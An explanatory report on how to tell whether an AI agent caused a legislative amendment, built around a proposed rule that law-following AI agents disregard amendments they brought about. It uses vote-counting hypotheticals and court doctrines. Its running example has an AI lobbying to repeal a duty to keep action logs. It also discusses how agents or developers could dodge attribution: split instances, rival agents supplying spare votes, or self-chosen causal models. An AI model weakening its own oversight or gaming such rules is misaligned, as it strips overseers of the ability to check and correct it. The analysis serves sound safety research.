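# Attributing legislative amendments to AI influence when many causes contributed

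## What would it mean for an AI to discount the amendments it caused?

An amendment to a law usually has many causes, including the members who voted for it, the lobbyists who argued with them, the staff who wrote the text, and the voters whose opinions had shifted. Attributing the amendment, or deciding who or what brought it about, is therefore rarely simple. Attribution becomes useful in practice when AI systems are among the possible causes. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed building AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that obey the law. Such an agent could gain from a change in the law that binds it, and might be able to help bring that change about. One possible safeguard is to have the agent ignore, in its own conduct, any amendment it caused, but this requires a rule for identifying those amendments.

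### Law-following AI and its moving target

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal actions even when they would benefit its user or owner. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, sketched the idea in online posts in 2022. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, developed it much more fully. It argued that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that honour those duties.

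O'Keefe and colleagues start from the relation between a principal, who gives instructions, and an agent, who carries them out. A loyal agent acts for its principal's benefit, but loyalty alone does not determine what the agent does when the principal would profit from a crime. They use the name "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only where liability would hurt its principal, and breaks it where the principal stands to gain and detection looks unlikely. A law-following AI treats the law as a side constraint, pursuing its principal's goals only by legal means. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every statute. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, are open to letting an agent run some legal risk, and think the case for law-following is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

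The main reason to constrain AI agents by law, rather than by values the developer picks, is legitimacy. A democracy's statutes have a better claim to do this than the ethical views of a few companies' staff. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and that courts exist to settle disputes about what the legal ones mean.

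Older writing on automated compliance mostly described programmers translating a few legal rules into code before a machine went into service. A rule coded this way doesn't change until somebody rewrites the program. O'Keefe and colleagues think this method is outdated because language models can read statutes in ordinary language and look up the current text. They want agents to follow the law in general and expect them to be able to track relevant changes in it.

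So the agent in effect follows the law as it currently stands, not a fixed copy of it. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to shape how AI systems behave, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) see this as one advantage of the approach. When a legislature enacts, amends or repeals a statute, the target of alignment updates "automatically", and the public can steer AI conduct through existing institutions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers would still need to keep updating both the legal materials that agents rely on and the tests of agents' compliance. Changes in the law can remove constraints on an AI system as well as add them.

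A change in the law has a larger effect when many AI systems follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge's ruling could change the conduct of every law-following AI at once, and they suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges should hear such disputes first. The same concern applies to statutes, which can reach at least as far as a ruling.

The side constraint does not prevent an agent from helping to bring about a more permissive statute. Persuading a legislator, drafting a bill for a committee and answering a staff member's questions are all ordinarily legal. An agent that would never break a rule may still help to repeal it, and once the repeal takes effect, the constraint no longer stops the agent from doing what the rule prohibited.

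### Kolt's circularity argument

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) develops this worry into an objection to the whole approach. Kolt expects advanced AI agents to hold several positions in the legal system at once. They will be subject to law in practice, because their conduct will either comply with it or not. They will use contracts and perhaps courts, and they will also write, interpret and enforce law. Because these roles overlap, an agent with influence over the rules that apply to it has an opportunity to write its own law. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones laxly, and so removes obstacles to its own online transactions or those of other agents.

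Legal alignment resembles an older idea from the study of the internet, Lawrence Lessig's idea that law can regulate code. This requires law to come from somewhere other than the code it regulates. If AI agents write part of the law, people are steering AI agents with rules that AI agents helped write, which Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular".

The evidence supports only part of the premise. AI systems do produce legal text. Kolt cites a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates, which has indicated that it plans to do the same nationally. His nearest case of an AI shaping its own rules is the document that Anthropic calls the constitution of its model Claude. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors and says that in many cases they supplied first-draft text. But that document is company policy, not a statute, and as Kolt observes,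 the models did not scheme their way into the drafting; people invited them. These cases show that AI systems can supply the words of a rule and that people will adopt them. None shows an agent changing a statute to its own advantage, so the argument concerns an opportunity that agents may come to have.

Circularity also comes in degrees, which Kolt's phrase tends to obscure. If AI agents influenced one clause of a large legal code, the rest of the code still constrains them from outside. But influence over even one clause may make circularity a serious problem if human supervision depends on that clause.

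Kolt compares the problem to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body that regulates it. He considers accepting that law and AI will shape each other, including other scholars' proposals to give agents legal rights. He warns that this could leave people with less say over their own legal system. He does not propose a way to separate the legal changes an agent caused from the rest.

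### The discount rule and a running example

One way to break the circle would be a discount rule, under which an AI keeps acting as if the legislature had never made the amendments that the AI caused. The amendments remain valid law for everyone else, but that AI gets no benefit from them.

Neither Kolt's article nor the workshop proceedings contain such a rule. Kolt and colleagues list the effect of AI participation in lawmaking among the open questions of their field. The discount rule and its vocabulary were devised for this report to address a problem they raise.

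In a hypothetical legislature of 101 members, all of whom vote, a motion needs 51 votes to pass. A statute requires AI agents to keep logs of their actions, which people can later use to check what an agent did. An amendment would end that requirement. An AI agent lawfully argues for the amendment and moves four members from no to yes. Each of these is a "moved vote", meaning that the member would have voted the other way without the AI's influence. The amendment passes by 60 votes to 41 in version A and by 52 to 49 in version B. The AI did the same thing in both versions, but the amendment had nine more votes than it needed in A and only one more in B.

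Under a plain law-following design, the agent may stop keeping logs as soon as the amendment takes effect, whether or not it caused the amendment. Under a discount rule, it must first determine whether it did. If so, it continues keeping logs, while a rival company's agent that took no part in the campaign may stop.

Two suggestions by O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this. One is that courts, which can already annul unlawful decisions by government agencies, might also set aside regulatory directives that are "substantially traceable to" AI henchmen. Like a discount rule, this remedy depends on tracing a legal change back to an AI, and the word "substantially" leaves open how much of the change must come from the AI. It differs from a discount rule in most other respects. A court applies it, it voids the directive for everyone, and it is aimed at agents that are not law-following. The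 agent in the example broke no law, and the amendment it argued for remains in force.

The other suggestion, which is closer in spirit, concerns unclear cases, where a law-following AI might judge what is legal by predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues say that in making this prediction, the AI should not count on bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, or persuading the president to pardon it. Such methods might change the outcome of a case, but not whether the conduct was legal. They compare this to federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would decide a question. A federal court may not base its prediction on knowing that the swing justice takes bribes.

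A ruling obtained by a bribe is poor evidence of what the law is. A discount rule extends this idea from courts to legislatures, where it is somewhat less persuasive. An amendment that won a majority after lawful argument is the law, and one can object that enacted law binds regardless of what caused it. A better comparison may be reward tampering, in which an AI system raises its score by interfering with the process that computes the score. The usual aim there, as with a discount rule, is to make the interference worthless to the system.

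### What an attribution rule has to deliver

A discount rule needs an attribution rule to decide whether, or how far, an amendment counts as caused by the AI. The attribution rule can produce either a verdict (caused or not caused) or a weight. The agent can act on a verdict directly, but a weight requires a further step, perhaps a threshold, before the agent can act on it. If the weight is one quarter, for example, it is unclear what keeping a quarter of a logging duty would amount to.

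The agent also needs a baseline law to fall back on, meaning the law as it would stand without the AI's own influence. Often this will be the old text, as in the example, where it is the logging duty from before the vote. But suppose that, without the AI's influence, the chamber would have agreed on a compromise that cut the period for keeping logs from five years to one. The baseline law would then be a one-year duty. An agent that went back to five years would be discounting more than its own influence, but one that kept logs for one year would be obeying a law that no legislature enacted and that exists only in somebody's estimate of what would have happened. Anyone can look up the old text, and for many purposes that might be reason enough to settle for it.

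Later legislation makes the baseline harder to determine. Some years afterwards, a new majority might rewrite the whole statute with no AI involved, and leave out a logging duty because the old statute no longer contained one. An attribution rule applied to one amendment at a time doesn't settle whether that omission is still attributable to the AI.

The discount rule is easiest to apply to amendments that loosen a duty. If the logging duty is repealed, the agent can still keep logs and so comply with both the baseline law and the law in force. But if the AI caused an amendment that created a new duty, acting as if the amendment had never passed would mean breaking the law. A sensible discount rule would therefore add to the constraints of enacted law without removing any. Even then, the baseline law and the law in force could conflict, for example if an amendment replaced the duty to keep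 logs with a duty to delete them to protect privacy. No agent could obey both, and a law-following agent would have to delete the logs.

### Which system counts as "the AI"?

In "caused by the AI", "the AI" can mean one running instance working on a single task, the model (the trained system from which a developer starts many instances), or every copy of that model, including those other companies have built into their products. Kolt gives a reason to take the wider readings seriously. He expects agents to run on a handful of base models, so an agent drafting legislation and another writing judicial opinions may share the same model, with its values and quirks. Their actions could then be highly correlated, even if the agents look separate.

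Whether a model's instances are counted separately or together can determine whether the AI made the difference. In a modified version B, four instances of one model each speak to one member. If any single instance is removed, 51 yes votes remain and the amendment still passes, so no instance made the difference by itself. If the model is removed, all four votes go back to no and the amendment fails with 48 yes votes, so the instances made the difference together.

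A narrow unit is also easy to get around. If only the instance that did the persuading has to keep logs, every other copy of the model can stop keeping them, including copies run for the same owner. The developer could retire the lobbying instance after the vote and lose nothing.

Widening the unit creates the opposite problem. Copies of a popular model may be summarising reports and suggesting wording in hundreds of legislative offices, in which case hardly any amendment would be free of its influence. Depending on how little influence the attribution rule treats as enough, the agent could end up discounting most new law and following an increasingly outdated version of the statute book. It would then lose the automatic updating that made law attractive as a target. A wide unit also requires information that no single instance has, since an instance does not usually know what its copies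 said to other people. Kolt and colleagues favour registering AI models and identifying individual systems so that outsiders can study how they engage with the law. Any unit wider than the instance seems to need a register of that sort.

Finally, it seems more consistent to count the four votes as the agent's influence even when it was acting on instructions. If a trade association told the agent to lobby, the influence arguably belongs to the association, which could have hired human lobbyists to make the same case. But a discount rule is meant to keep an agent from loosening its own constraints, and they are just as loose afterwards whoever gave the order. In the original example, a single instance spoke to all four members, so the four votes it moved belong to "the AI" on every way of counting.

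## Would the amendment have passed without the AI?

The most familiar attribution rule is the but-for test, which lawyers use to settle most questions of factual causation. Under this test, an AI caused an amendment to pass if the amendment would have failed without the AI's influence.

Applying the test to the running example means returning the four moved votes to the no side and recounting. Version A, which passed by 60 to 41, would still pass by 56 to 45, but version B, which passed by 52 to 49, would fail by 48 to 53. The AI therefore caused the amendment to pass in B but not in A, so it must keep logging in B and may stop in A. More generally, if Y members voted yes and the AI moved m of them, the AI is a but-for cause whenever Y − m is less than 51. To count as a cause, the AI would need to have moved at least ten of the 60 yes votes in version A, or at least two of the 52 in version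 B.

A discount rule is meant to deny the AI any benefit from its own influence. In version A there was no benefit to deny, because the logging duty would have been removed without the AI, so the baseline law already includes the amendment. This makes the verdict depend on 97 members whom the AI never influenced, which would be arbitrary if the rule were judging the AI's conduct. Probably the best argument for the but-for test is that it follows almost directly from the definition of baseline law.

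### Two AIs that both escape

The argument is weaker when a second AI is also lobbying. Suppose that two agents, built on different models and working for rival companies, each move four different members, and the amendment passes by 56 to 45. Without either one of the agents, it would still have passed by 52 to 49, so neither is a but-for cause and both may stop keeping logs. If neither had lobbied, the amendment would have failed by 48 to 53. It therefore passed only because AI agents lobbied for it, yet neither agent has to discount it.

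This is a case of overdetermination, in which more causes were present than the outcome needed. The amendment had five votes to spare. Each agent moved fewer than five votes, but together they moved more, so the amendment would still have passed if either agent had been absent, but not if both had. Tested individually, each agent therefore avoids attribution. The same would be true of eight agents that moved one vote each. A lone agent can't avoid attribution by persuading extra members, because the test subtracts every vote it moved. It can do so only when someone else supplies the spare votes, as each agent does here for the other.

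Counting every instance of a model as one AI would cover both agents if they ran on the same model, but not if they came from rival developers.

Courts have long faced this problem in negligence cases. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither person is a but-for cause of the loss. American courts have held both liable. In 1991 the High Court of Australia decided that the but-for test should not be the only test of causation in negligence, partly because it works poorly when an injury has several causes. One of the five judges, Justice McHugh, wanted to keep it as the only test because he thought common-sense exceptions would make decisions less consistent. His worry has some force for an AI that must apply the rule to itself, since a vague exception is easy to interpret in one's own favour. The NESS test is a more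 precise way to count both fires as causes, since it treats something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result.

### What changes when the AI is gone

Subtracting votes assumes that everything else would have stayed the same, including the other members' votes, the text of the amendment and the date of the vote. This is often doubtful because legislators respond to one another. Party whips count likely votes before a bill reaches the floor, and a sponsor who expects to lose has little reason to press ahead with the same text.

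In version B, a sponsor who counted 48 votes might have withdrawn the amendment, or might have won the three missing votes by settling for a one-year logging duty. In the second case, the AI would still be a but-for cause of the repeal, but without the AI a compromise amendment would have passed rather than the original failing by 48 to 53.

Subtraction can also understate the AI's effect. Suppose that in version A six members had no strong view and voted yes only because the AI's four converts made the amendment look certain to pass. Without the AI, the amendment loses ten votes rather than four and fails with 50. Those six fit the definition of moved votes even though the AI never spoke to them, so an agent that counts only the people it talked to will get the wrong answer.

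Opponents' reactions can cause the opposite error. Suppose the AI's campaign in version B alarmed a privacy group, which talked five members out of supporting the amendment. Without the AI, the yes side loses the four votes the AI moved but regains those five, and the amendment passes by 53 to 48. On balance, the AI made the amendment harder to pass, though subtracting only the four votes makes the AI look decisive.

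The hardest choice is how to treat substitutes. If the trade association that ran the agent would otherwise have hired a human lobbyist who won over the same four members, version B passes with or without the AI, and a literal but-for test would not attribute the amendment to the agent. An organisation with enough money can nearly always find another lobbyist, so the literal test would clear most agents that work for rich principals. The alternative is to assume that the AI did not act and that nobody took its place. This seems closer to the purpose of a discount rule, since the agent did loosen its own constraint, but the resulting baseline is partly invented because it is no longer the law that would really have existed.

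Fully answering what would have happened without the AI requires forecasting bargaining that never took place. It is simpler to subtract the votes the AI changed from the recorded vote, but the number of changed votes is itself uncertain.

### Narrow votes and missing counts

How often the test would catch an AI depends on how close votes tend to be. Mulligan and Hunter's *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* provides related evidence from elections to the US Congress and state legislatures. About one in 100,000 votes in the congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in the state elections, was cast for a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. Moderately close contests, with a winning margin under ten percentage points, were more common than landslides.

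These figures come from legislative elections, so they don't give a rate for legislators voting on bills. One-vote margins were mostly more frequent in smaller elections, so they might be more frequent still in a chamber of 101 members. But the pattern reversed among the smallest national elections, and legislators, unlike voters, have party whips. An AI that moves several votes would also be decisive more often than one voter. Under the but-for test, most AIs that lobby for bills won't count as causes if bills usually pass comfortably, but many more will if party leaders tend to stop bargaining once they have a bare majority.

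Some measures pass without a count. In a voice vote, the presiding officer judges which side is louder, and under unanimous consent a measure passes if nobody objects. Neither procedure produces a total from which to subtract the votes an AI may have influenced. Because one objection can block unanimous consent, an AI that persuaded a single member not to object may have changed how and when the measure passed, even if nearly everyone supported it.

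### The same-decision test in American courts

When somebody claims that lawmakers acted from a forbidden motive, American judges ask whether they would have made the same decision without it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb, where the 1970 census had counted 27 Black residents out of 64,000. The land was zoned for single-family houses only, and the village board voted six to one against changing that. The developer and others sued, alleging racial discrimination.

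The court held that an unequal effect on different races was not enough by itself to make the refusal unconstitutional. The plaintiffs had to prove a discriminatory purpose. It did not have to be the only purpose or the main one, because lawmakers rarely act for a single reason. It was enough that race was "a motivating factor". Proof of that would shift the burden to the village to show that it would have made the same decision without the forbidden purpose. If it did, the plaintiffs could no longer fairly "attribute" their injury to discrimination. The plaintiffs failed to prove the motive, so the court never reached the second step.

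The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a law would have passed without one of its motives in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985). Alabama's 1901 constitution barred people from voting if they had been convicted of any of a long list of crimes, including any crime "involving moral turpitude". Officials had kept two people off the voter rolls because each had once passed a worthless cheque. The court said that once challengers show that racial discrimination was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor, the law's defenders must show that it would have passed without that factor. Alabama argued that the delegates had also wanted to stop poor white people from voting. The court still struck down the provision because it found that the delegates would not have adopted it without the racial motive, which it called a "but-for" motivation.

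The judges based this conclusion on the convention's proceedings, historical studies and the testimony of two historians. They did not recalculate the result with anyone's vote removed. They acknowledged that motives become harder to establish as a body grows, and repeated an older warning that one legislator's reasons for making a speech may not be why scores of others vote the same way. But the evidence was unusually plain. The convention's president had announced the aim of establishing white supremacy in his opening address, and the state's lawyer conceded that race had played a part. A modern amendment that both human and AI lobbyists supported would seldom leave such a clear record.

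The court also saw a difficulty with removing one cause and asking whether a law would still have passed. In *Arlington Heights*, it quoted its earlier observation that removing even a "subordinate" purpose may shift the whole consensus behind a statute. Removing a few votes can have the same effect, as with the six members who joined what looked like the winning side.

These judges were asking about lawmakers' own reasons, not about lobbying or AI. An attribution rule has to deal with an outsider who gave lawmakers reasons, but the two-step structure still carries over fairly easily. Someone would first have to show that the AI's influence was a motivating factor in the amendment's passage. The AI would then have to either show that the amendment would have passed anyway or continue keeping logs.

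Putting the burden of proof on the AI doesn't change the result in versions A and B, where the numbers are known. The AI can point to 56 remaining votes in A but has no such evidence in B. The burden matters when the evidence is limited. If the chamber passed the amendment by voice vote, the AI has no count to cite and the logging duty continues, whereas putting the burden on its critics would end the duty. One reason to put the burden on the AI is that it, or its operator, may know more than anyone else about what it said to members. Another is that mistakenly keeping logs will often do less harm than mistakenly stopping.

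Shifting the burden of proof does not help with overdetermination. In the case of the two rival agents, each can prove that 52 yes votes would remain without it, so both still escape responsibility.

The shift in the burden of proof also has limits. In *Abbott v. Perez*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Hunter* and said that past discrimination does not by itself reverse the burden. Applied to AI, this would mean that an agent that played a part in one amendment does not have to disprove playing a part in the next. If a later legislature rewrites the statute, anyone who claims that the agent influenced the new version has to show it.

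### "Could have" in the Swiss Federal Court

Swiss judges have applied a lower standard. *1C_338/2018* (2019), a decision of the Tribunal fédéral, the country's highest court, concerned a national vote on 28 February 2016. The proposal would have amended the constitution to stop the state from penalising married couples, notably in tax and social insurance. Voters rejected it by 1,664,224 to 1,609,152, or 50.8 per cent to 49.2, although most cantons accepted it. If about one in sixty no voters had voted yes, the proposal would have won the popular vote.

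Before the vote, the government told voters that about 80,000 two-income married couples paid extra federal tax. In June 2018 it corrected the number to roughly 454,000. The old figure was based on data from 2001 and omitted couples with children, and the government had never told voters that it was an estimate. The mistake did not affect the published cost of reform, so the proposal seemed to cost more per couple helped than it really did. A citizen, Claude Béglé, asked the court to annul the vote.

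When someone challenges a vote before or soon after it takes place, Swiss judges annul the result if the violation was serious and could have influenced the outcome. They look at the margin, the gravity of the violation and its importance for the vote as a whole. They let the result stand if the chance of a different outcome is too slight to take seriously. A challenge made long afterwards faces a stricter standard, under which the court also weighs legal certainty and the fact that nobody can repeat the vote under the original conditions.

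The stricter standard applied here, and the court still annulled the vote. The margin was narrow, the error was large, and newspapers, broadcasters and politicians had widely repeated the figure. The government cited survey evidence that many people had voted no because the proposal defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman. The court would not rely on it because nobody could establish which argument had persuaded each voter, and some might have voted no because they thought the tax problem affected few couples. Béglé did not have to prove that the error had changed anyone's vote.

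Legal certainty counted for less than usual because voters had rejected the proposal, so annulling the vote did not remove any law in force. The court contrasted this with an earlier company tax reform that voters had approved. When that vote was challenged, the reform was already in force and many firms had arranged their affairs around it. Tschentscher, Gutmann and Ruchti record that the 2019 annulment was the first of a national vote in Swiss history. It did not lead to a new result, because the campaign committee withdrew the proposal after the government revoked its validation of the old result (Bundesrat, 2019). The Tribunal fédéral's press release *Initiative « Pour le couple et la famille »* (2020) reports that the court accepted the withdrawal without requiring a second vote.

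A narrow margin helps a challenger but is not essential. In 1988 the same court annulled a regional vote in which 56.7 per cent had rejected the Laufen district joining the canton of Basel-Landschaft, because the government of Bern had intervened in the financing of the campaign. An unlawful intervention is not always enough to annul a vote. In a dispute over a proposal to reform the Swiss monetary system, the court found a press release by the cantonal finance directors unlawful but let the vote stand because of the release's limited importance and publicity, according to a case summary published by Omnilex.

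The American and Swiss tests both tend to treat doubt as a reason to reject the result, but they differ when the evidence is mixed. In the lower court's version of the test in *Hunter*, the law's defenders had to prove by a "preponderance of the evidence" that it would have passed anyway, meaning that this was more likely than not. Suppose an AI has good grounds to think that an amendment had a 70 per cent chance of passing without it. That meets the American burden, so the AI may stop keeping logs. Under the Swiss standard for early challenges, a 30 per cent chance of a different outcome is large enough to take seriously, so the AI would probably have to keep logging.

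"Could have" might also cover version A. If the AI is known to have moved exactly four members, the outcome could not have depended on it, at least by simple subtraction. But if the AI spoke to all 60 members who voted yes and nobody knows how many it persuaded, there is a serious possibility that it persuaded ten, and it has to discount the amendment. The two rival agents would be in a similar position. Each moved four votes and the amendment had five to spare, so undercounting either agent's votes by two would be enough for "could have" to apply.

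Legal certainty is a weaker objection to a discount rule than to annulment, because under a discount rule companies that relied on the amendment can keep their plans, except perhaps the one whose agent did the lobbying.

The larger difficulty is that judges in both countries ask about the outcome only after they have found something wrong, such as a racist motive or false information from the government. The AI in the running example argued lawfully, and nothing in the example suggests that it said anything false. If judges didn't have to find a wrong first, the "could have" test would cover almost any amendment on which an AI had advised enough legislators. A minimum probability could narrow the test instead, but the Swiss judges gave no number for theirs.

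## What does the NESS test say about votes won with room to spare?

Under the but-for test, neither of the rival agents counted as a cause. The NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set") is the best-known attempt to fix this problem. Under this test, an AI is a cause if its influence was part of a set of actual conditions that was enough for the amendment to pass, but would not have been enough without that influence. It doesn't matter that other conditions might have been enough too.

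### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The idea goes back to *Causation in the Law*, a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The philosopher J.L. Mackie gave a similar account in 1965, using the example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit could not have caused the fire alone, because something flammable also had to be nearby, but together the two were enough. Other causes, such as lightning, could also have started a fire. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

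Richard Wright, an American scholar of tort law, developed the idea into a test for legal cases in articles published in 1985 and 1988. Fumerton and Kress (2001) point out in *Causation and the Law* that Mackie's account excludes causes of overdetermined outcomes, whereas Wright's includes them. Wright would also treat an outcome as overdetermined if five people each put one drop of poison in somebody's coffee and three drops are enough to kill. The difference between the two accounts matters a good deal for voting, because a committee that needs three yes votes and gets five is in much the same position.

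### Every moved vote counts

In version A, the amendment passed 60 to 41, and the AI moved four of the yes votes. Those four and any 47 of the other 56 yes votes are enough to pass the amendment, but the 47 alone are not, so the AI is a cause under the NESS test. The nine remaining yes votes do not affect this result. Each of the two rival agents is a cause for the same reason, because its four votes and 47 other yes votes make a majority.

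Under the NESS test, a wider margin doesn't prevent attribution to the AI. Suppose the amendment passes by 101 to 0 and the AI persuaded only one member to vote yes. That member's vote and 50 others are enough to pass the amendment, but the 50 alone are not. The same reasoning applies whenever an amendment passes in this chamber with at least one yes vote the AI won, because any set of 51 yes votes that includes such a vote is too small without it. The AI therefore avoids attribution only if it persuaded nobody to vote yes.

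The NESS test solves the problem of the rival agents by making the margin irrelevant, but this has a drawback. The AI gained nothing in the 101–0 vote, since the chamber would have ended the logging duty by 100 to 1 without it, but the AI would still have to keep logs. If "the AI" means every copy of a popular model, the test would probably attribute most new law to it.

Describing the outcome more exactly does not seem to let the but-for test reach the same verdicts. German criminal courts ask whether the result "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the defendant's act, and without the AI there would have been no 60–41 vote. But Satzger (2014), in *Kausalität und Gremienentscheidungen*, an article for law students on causation and board decisions, accepts that such details count only if they have some connection with the interest the law protects. The manufacturer of a murder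 victim's undershirt did not cause the death, even though the victim would otherwise have died in a different undershirt. The exact tally looks like a detail of this kind, because the logging duty is gone whether 56 or 60 members voted to end it.

### The leather-spray directors

The best-known court decision on surplus votes concerns company directors rather than legislators. In the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on criminal liability for a harmful product. From late 1980, people who had used certain leather sprays reported coughing, fever and difficulty breathing, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. At a special meeting on 12 May 1981, the manufacturer's directors agreed to improve the warnings and commission outside tests, but to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a genuine defect or a provable risk to consumers. The heads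 of two sales subsidiaries then adopted the decision for their own companies. The manufacturer began a recall in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened. The trial court based its convictions for dangerous bodily harm on 38 injuries that followed the meeting.

Under the but-for test, each director could argue that his vote changed nothing, because the others would have outvoted him if he had supported a recall. If all of them could use that defence, nobody would be responsible for a decision they had all made.

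The BGH rejected the defence. Each director had to do everything he reasonably could to bring about the recall. If he did not, his failure was a cause of the recall not happening, and he was criminally liable even if the other directors would have blocked him. The court upheld the convictions of four directors and acquitted the chief chemist, who had advised the meeting that there was no reason for a recall.

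The NESS test would also treat each vote in a unanimous decision as a cause. But the court held the directors liable on other grounds. It treated those who unanimously decided against a necessary recall as joint perpetrators, each answerable for what they did together. The directors also had a duty to protect customers from a danger their own companies had created. The two rival agents have no common plan, and neither has a legal duty to prevent the amendment. The judgment is therefore good authority against the excuse that one vote changed nothing, but weaker authority for treating unconnected lobbyists as causes of the same law.

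### Which votes may the set contain?

*A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) distinguishes two versions of the NESS test for voting. In both, a yes voter helped cause a proposal to pass if some group of voters would win with that person's vote and lose without it. The narrow version requires everyone in the group to have voted yes, while the wide version allows the group to include people who voted no.

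They illustrate the difference with six voters, a to f. A proposal passes if its supporters include a, b and c, or a, b and d, or a, e and f. Voters a to e vote yes and f votes no, so the proposal passes. Both versions count a, b, c and d as causes. The proposal would still have passed if either c or d alone had voted no, but a, b and c form a winning group that needs c, and a, b and d form one that needs d. The wide version also counts e as a cause. The narrow version does not, because every winning group that needs e also needs f, who voted no.

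Their first answer is that it depends on whether a no vote is an act or the default. Counting c as a cause means imagining that d had voted no, while counting e means imagining that f had voted yes. If voting yes and voting no are equal and opposite acts, it would be odd to allow only one of these. But if voting no is the default, equivalent to not acting, the narrow version is better. Counting e would then be like saying that a harmless glass of wine helped kill a man who ate poisoned mushrooms, because the wine would have killed him if somebody had poisoned it too.

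Felsenthal and Machover favour the narrow version. They think a voter whose vote was critical to the actual result should bear at least as much responsibility as one whose vote was not, but a numerical measure they derive from the wide version can violate this principle.

The narrow version also seems right for amendments, since a no vote leaves the existing law in place. The choice between versions makes no difference in the chamber of 101, because every vote has the same weight and any yes voter can be grouped with 50 others who actually voted yes. It could matter in a committee whose rules give some members special powers. Under the narrow version, even successful persuasion does not always count as a cause. If the AI had persuaded only e in the six-voter example, its influence would not count.

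### The member's decision and the chamber's

The definition of a moved vote contains a but-for test. Someone who rejects that test for the chamber's decision could reasonably reject it for the member's decision too, and apply NESS to both. The AI would then be a cause of the amendment if its argument helped cause a member's yes vote and that vote helped cause the amendment to pass.

This changes the treatment of a member whom a party whip would have persuaded anyway. Suppose the AI and the whip both spoke to her, and either argument would have been enough. Her vote is overdetermined, and both arguments are causes under NESS. Now suppose the whip planned to call her only if she was still undecided on the eve of the vote, and the AI convinced her first. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before a second can. The AI's argument is a cause, but the whip's call is not,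 because it never happened and so can't belong to any set of actual conditions. In both cases, NESS attributes her vote to the AI even though it is not a moved vote.

The resulting rule is very broad. An AI could count as a cause of an amendment because it helped persuade one member, even if she would have voted yes anyway and the chamber didn't need her vote.

The test is also easier to apply to the chamber's result than to one legislator's vote. Under the chamber's rules, 51 votes are enough, but no comparable rule specifies what is enough to persuade a legislator. Fumerton and Kress object that the NESS test presupposes a deterministic world, in which the right conditions guarantee the result. If the AI's argument raised the probability that a legislator would vote yes from 40 to 70 per cent, and nothing else settled her vote, then no set of conditions was sufficient for it. Perhaps all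 her beliefs and circumstances together did guarantee her vote, but nobody could describe them completely.

### When is a set sufficient?

Suppose the member had firmly promised the whip her vote before she read the AI's message. The message would have been enough to persuade her, but it came too late to affect her decision. It should not count as a cause, though that conclusion is surprisingly hard to reach with the NESS test.

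Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the difficulty with a variant of one of Wright's examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone is not, so the test appears to count Claire's act as a cause too. Wright answered that the poison was a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition to the set doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because once Pamela has drunk the poisoned tea she dies whether or not David shoots her. If the condition belongs in the set anyway, perhaps the set should also include that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient" that would show where to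 stop adding conditions.

Wright could require the set to be causally sufficient, so that the poison has to work through the process that actually killed her. But Fumerton and Kress point out that his definition of causation would then be close to circular, because it would rely on an unexplained idea of causal sufficiency.

Halpern, a computer scientist, would start from a causal model, which consists of the relevant variables, the values each can take, and equations for how they depend on one another. On this approach, one thing causes another only relative to a model. For the late message, a suitable model would include a variable for whether the member was still undecided when she read it.

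The range of values each variable can take can matter as much as the list of variables. In another example that Halpern takes from Wright, one company discharges 15 units of waste, a second discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The first company is clearly a cause. If it could discharge only 15 units or none, the second company's 13 units are not necessary to any sufficient set, so the second company is not a cause. But if the first company could also have discharged just four units, those four plus the 13 would be enough and the four alone would not, so the second company is a cause too.

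Version A has the same structure. The 56 other yes votes are enough without the AI's four, which are not enough on their own. If the 56 members decide separately, a sufficient set can combine just 47 of their votes with the AI's four. That set needs the AI's votes, so the AI is a cause. But if all 56 belong to one party and vote as their leader instructs, a model could represent them with a single variable that supplies either 56 votes or none. No sufficient set would then need the AI's four, so the AI would not be a cause. Whether the AI must keep logs would depend on whether someone modelled the party as one variable or as 56.

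Halpern thinks it is an advantage that people have to argue openly about which model best describes the world. This seems fair when opposing lawyers argue before a judge, but it is less reassuring when the AI whose conduct is at stake chooses the model alone.

Formal models do not necessarily narrow the test. The definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats every yes voter in an 11–0 election as a cause. Halpern uses a separate measure, degree of responsibility, to distinguish that result from a 6–5 win.

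### Beckers's difference-making condition

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses causal models to supply the missing definition. A set of conditions is sufficient for a result if the model's equations produce that result whatever values the variables outside the set take. A direct cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set whose conditions all actually held. Direct causes can also form a chain, such as from the AI's argument to a member's vote and from that vote to the amendment.

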